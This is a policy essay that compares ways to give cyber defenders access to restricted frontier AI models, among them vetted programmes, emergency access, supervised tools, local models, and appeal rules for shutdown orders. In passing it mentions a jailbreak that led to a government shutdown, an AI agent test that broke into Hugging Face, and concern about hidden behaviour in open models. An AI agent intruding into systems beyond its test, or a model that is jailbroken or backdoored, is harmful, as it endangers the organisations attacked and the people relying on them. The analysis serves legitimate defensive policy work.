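Whoever chooses the names on the list also has a great deal of power. Under the voluntary American scheme for new models, the government selects "trusted partners" for early access, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). The White House finished the scheme's framework in early August but shares the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was unclear whether any foreign government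 could qualify. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that the framework calls for high-security storage of the models and detailed logs of who uses them, which a small defender might struggle to provide. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) asked whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner gives a hypothetical example of abuse in which the government, with no public rules to follow, could secretly give one political party's national committee a new model before an election and withhold it from the other. A security firm left off the list has a similar problem in practice, because it cannot show that it meets criteria it has never seen.

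### Identity checks before an attack

The vetting programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic admit applicants who meet set conditions, so defenders don't have to wait for an invitation. OpenAI says it had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces for Daybreak by early September. That is many more than Glasswing's roughly 200 members, but a small fraction of the organisations that run software worth attacking.

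Hugging Face could have applied to OpenAI's scheme at any time after February. If it had, OpenAI's models would probably have analysed more of its log, since the scheme covered malware analysis. They might not have analysed all of it, because they still refused some requests from approved users.

The weakness of this design is that a company may not get access in time. OpenAI says an employee can start a company's application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. The agent moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, when the right administrator might be hard to reach. Approval also applies only to a particular organisation or workspace. OpenAI tells customers with access problems to check that they are using the approved one, so a responder who logs in through the wrong account may face the ordinary filters during an emergency. A company that relies on vetted access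 should test it during an exercise.

In June, Anthropic could have used identity records to narrow the shutdown, restoring Fable 5 to individual customers who had already proved they were American. Company accounts would have been harder, because people of different nationalities may share one. Checking everyone would have been a lot of work to avoid an 18-day interruption, since Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model.

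Vetting users does not remove the need to judge their purpose either. OpenAI lets members test systems they do not own if they have explicit authorisation. It knows whom to hold responsible if a member lies about having it, but the threat of being held responsible deters a security company with a reputation more than a thief using that company's password.

### Emergency access for responders under attack

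Under emergency access, a developer would loosen its filters for an organisation under attack, for a few days and for a narrow set of tasks. OpenAI did something similar after attacks on American water systems in 2026, when it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free use of its models, along with Daybreak access and technical help. By OpenAI's account, teams used the support to review code and settings, write patches and confirm that they worked, while the water kept running. The company did not say how many utilities took part or how soon after the attacks they got access. It also chose whom to help, whereas a hospital attacked next month would need a standing procedure it could use itself.

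An attacker could pose as a defender who urgently needs access and send the developer a convincing log of his own attack. The developer therefore needs someone who can vouch for the applicant within an hour or so, such as a national incident-response team or a response firm it has already vetted. In the United States, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) serves thousands of public bodies, including utilities, hospitals and schools. OpenAI began a pilot with it in September to train public-sector defenders and help them use Daybreak. MS-ISAC could confirm that a caller works for the water company he names, though it would need staff on duty at weekends.

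The developer can also limit the damage from a mistaken approval by restricting what the approved user can do with the model. Responders mostly need a model to put events in order, explain malicious code and list stolen credentials. An attacker who submits a record of his own break-in already knows most of this, although he might learn which traces he left behind. He would gain much more from a model that writes exploits for new targets, but few responders need exploits in the first hours. Approval for emergency access can therefore be quick and fairly lenient if the access covers only analysis.

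Such a scheme would have helped Hugging Face only if it had granted access before the company's engineers got GLM-5.2 running on their own machines. Anthropic's current target of two days for its lowest tier would have been too slow. Hugging Face also valued keeping the stolen credentials in its own systems, which hosted access would have prevented. Nobody at Hugging Face knew that the agent ran on OpenAI's models, so the company could have unknowingly sent its logs to the firm whose test had caused the break-in. OpenAI might then have recognised its own agent sooner, but a victim would not want its investigation to depend on that. A company without Hugging Face's hardware and engineers would have gained far more from such a scheme.

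Commerce could also have written an emergency exemption into its June letter, letting Anthropic serve organisations under attack while the ban lasted. Few would have used it because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been out for only three days, but such an exemption would matter in a longer ban on a model that security teams already relied on.

### Tools that return patches or findings

A developer can run the model itself, or let a vetted security company run it, and give the defender only the results. Anthropic's Claude Security and the products built by OpenAI's partners work this way to varying degrees. By September, OpenAI's partners had announced more than 35 products and services. The idea dates back at least to OpenAI's April plan, which would reach smaller infrastructure operators indirectly, according to TechInformed.

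This design probably reaches the most defenders, since a water company can use a list of repairs without knowing how to direct a model. But an attacker who poses as a customer can still learn where a flaw is from each proposed patch. Requiring proof of ownership does little to stop this for open-source code, because anyone can include a public library in their own project. A provider could reduce the risk by reporting serious flaws in shared code to the maintainers first and telling the customer once a fix exists.

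A foreign customer who receives only a finished patch never instructs the model. In June, Commerce would have found this use the hardest to justify treating as an export of the model, and it would have been among the safest to exempt. Without a written exemption, Anthropic might still have stopped supplying these patches, because the letter threatened criminal penalties and did not define access clearly enough to show whether they were covered. The exemption would have made little difference that month, because Anthropic did not add Mythos 5 to Claude Security until August.

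A code scanner could not have reconstructed the July break-in. Hugging Face could have hired a response firm with a less filtered model, but it would have had to trust the firm with its logs, and the firm would have needed prior approval for client work. Supervised tools for emergencies should therefore include log analysis as well as code repair.

### Local models approved in advance

After its break-in, Hugging Face advised defenders to prepare a local model. This includes having lawyers read the model's licence, engineers check that it fits on the available machines, and the security team test it on the log of an old incident. Defenders then don't have to apply for access during an attack. Attackers can download the same models without the developer checking their identity, so the burden of approvals falls only on defenders.

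Commerce's June letter did not affect models that people had already downloaded. A defender with Kimi K2.7 on its own machines could have kept using it. In July, advance approval would have let Hugging Face skip the failed attempts with hosted models.

Many organisations will share Saxe's worry about hidden behaviour in Chinese models. An approval process can reduce that danger. A model that reads logs needs no internet connection and no permission to change anything, so a company can run it on an isolated machine. It could still fail to report a stolen password, by accident or design, which is a reason to have a person or a model from another developer check the important findings. A company would need much stronger evidence that the model is safe before giving it control over live servers.

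Governments could test open-weight models and publish the results so that each hospital does not have to repeat the work. American policy may instead delay new American models. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that in August officials told AI companies they were considering bringing open-weight models into the pre-release review framework, which exempted them at the time. A slow review would force defenders to choose between an older American model and a newer Chinese one.

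### Notice, evidence and appeal

The designs discussed so far exempt some people from a restriction. Procedural rules instead make it harder to impose a bad restriction or keep one in force, so they help defenders who are not on any exemption list.

In June, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take its models down, and it says the government gave it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress similarly suggests that Congress could give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. It wants the same protections for open-weight models, and names the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early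 attempts at legislation.

Three days' notice in June would have let Anthropic run the jailbroken requests on other models before the shutdown. Officials would then have known that cheaper models could produce the same exploit demonstration. They might still have acted because they feared the next bypass, but they would have had to justify that fear openly. Giving Anthropic time to fix the problem would also have helped, since by the end of the month it had a classifier that nearly always blocked the technique.

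A notice period also leaves attackers with access to the model. If a universal jailbreak were spreading, three days could be disastrous, and published evidence might teach more people the technique. A better rule for urgent cases would let the government act at once but require it to justify the order quickly. For example, an order could lapse after seven days unless Commerce published its reasons and a judge approved an extension. Under that rule, the June order would have ended on 19 June, eleven days earlier than it did, or Commerce would have had to defend it in court. Ordinary lawsuits are slower, and access returned before any judge could rule on Legion LegalTech's lawsuit. To avoid spreading the jailbreak, Commerce could keep it secret and publish only how the model compared with others on the same tasks.

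These rules would not have unblocked Hugging Face, because no official had ordered the filters. A developer could adopt its own version of the rules, telling blocked users why it refused them and giving them a person to appeal to. In an emergency, that person would have to answer within the hour. Slower appeals would still help people like the Daybreak users who lost access in August, if the developer left their old access running during the review. That would also give an impostor a few more days, so a developer should be able to cut off an account immediately when it has evidence of misuse.

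### Promote, manage or deny by default

The most developed proposal comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). In 2025 its researchers introduced the term *differential access* for arranging access to AI so that defenders gain more than attackers. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) describes the aim as making the gap between the two sides as large as possible.

The institute offered developers three approaches, depending on a model's risk. Under *promote access*, for lower-risk abilities, a developer encourages wide use and may publish the model. *Manage access* is for medium risks and gives vetted users more access than the public. *Deny by default* limits the most dangerous abilities to a few selected defenders. The developer also considers how securely each defender could use the model and how much other people depend on that defender. Even the strictest approach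 is supposed to put defenders ahead of attackers. The June letter did not meet that standard, because it took Mythos 5 away from vetted security teams.

The institute also outlined specific schemes. One, which Glasswing resembles, is a small coalition of companies whose software everyone else relies on. Under another, many independent researchers could use exploit-writing abilities while the developer monitored them. This would give them access they now lack, since Anthropic and OpenAI still reserve those abilities for organisations. Under a third, the owner of a very capable model would attack other organisations' systems at their request and tell them what it found. A city could then learn how a foreign intelligence service might get into its water system without having access to the model itself.

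There is a weakness in ranking defenders by maturity. A small clinic with one overworked technician is both a poor candidate for a powerful model and an easy target. Ee and Kraprayoon's 2026 article deals with this directly. They argue that restricting a model only buys time, and that governments and companies have to use the time to promote defensive tools. They propose three steps:

- *Triage* means deciding whom to help first. Governments could start with suppliers that protect many customers, or with services such as water and power whose failure would do the most harm.
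- *Translation* means turning a model into something a hospital can safely operate. National laboratories could supply working copies of control systems for testing, so that a faulty tool does not shut down a real plant.
- *Distribution* means sending engineers to install the tools and train staff, since many organisations cannot hire such people themselves.

As an example of translation, they cite a programme at the American health research agency ARPA-H that is spending more than $40 million to find and patch flaws in hospital systems. They also want governments to commit to buying tools that meet a set standard, because security vendors have little reason to build for small customers with unusual old equipment.

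Ee and Kraprayoon say that training skilled staff could take years, but they put the lag of open-weight models at about eight months, and CAISI later estimated four months for GLM-5.3. Their programme is therefore probably better suited to preparing for the models of 2028 than to using the head start on any single model, but that is still a good reason to begin it.

### Government clearinghouse or legal duties

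CSIS would give the federal government a larger role. It wants the executive branch to act as a clearinghouse that ranks vulnerabilities, shares guidance and supplies technical help. Congress would fund repairs for open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities, and some defensive tools would be open source. A new federally funded research centre would collect data on break-ins. CSIS supports the 30-day review before a model's release but wants the process to be as transparent as possible, whereas the White House keeps the framework private. Its plan mostly concerns American networks, while Ee and Kraprayoon want allied countries to receive tools and engineers as well as model access.

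OpenAI's proposals have changed over the year. Its April plan centred on giving vetted defenders wider access, as TechInformed reports. OpenAI's August letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which over 150 organisations supported, called for governments to speed up trusted access programmes, especially for suppliers of critical infrastructure, and to get defensive AI to hospitals and water companies through security providers they already trust. OpenAI sells the access it asked governments to expand, though that does not make the request wrong.

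After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October, asked governments to require developers, companies that host models, companies that offer products based on them, and users to secure the systems they each control. The plan goes further than helping defenders by adding rules for AI suppliers, and those rules could prevent accidents like OpenAI's own. A duty on hosting companies might also catch attackers who rent an open-weight model, as the Russian hackers did through Hugging Face's service, but it would not reach a gang running the same model on its own machine.

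These plans differ over who should decide which defenders get access first. IAPS addressed its plan to developers, who know their models but also want to please their customers. CSIS relies on the government, which can spend public money and compare needs across industries but has so far kept its selection rules secret. Either approach would be easier to trust if the conditions for access were published and defenders could appeal to someone outside the developer and the agency.

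### Who would still be left out

Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media in June that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not". An exemption reduces this imbalance but cannot remove it, because defenders still have to qualify, and attackers who have substitutes for the restricted AI can avoid that process. Making defenders wait for approval becomes harder to justify as those substitutes improve.

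Vetted access and supervised tools also make defenders depend on a few American companies, and therefore on the American government. OpenAI aims for recipients to use up its $1 billion in subsidised access by about March 2027. A water utility that has reorganised its work around Daybreak may then have to start paying or stop using it. A contract could promise a fixed price and several months' notice, and the utility could keep a local model as a backup, but no contract with OpenAI or Anthropic would prevent the Commerce Department from restricting access.

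Foreign defenders are worse off than American ones under nearly every exemption design, because they may not be on Washington's list and their own governments cannot overrule it. A standing licence exception for private companies in most countries, as in the 2021 rule on intrusion tools, would protect them better than case-by-case approval. Allied governments could also vet their own companies and vouch for them to American developers, provided the developers and the Commerce Department accepted their vetting.

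Some small organisations will fit none of these designs. A village clinic may have no security supplier, no machine that can run a strong model and nobody with time to fill in an application. It depends on the companies that make its software, so the exemption that helps it most lets those companies' engineers use strong models, wherever they work, and install tested patches on the clinic's computers without anyone there having to ask.
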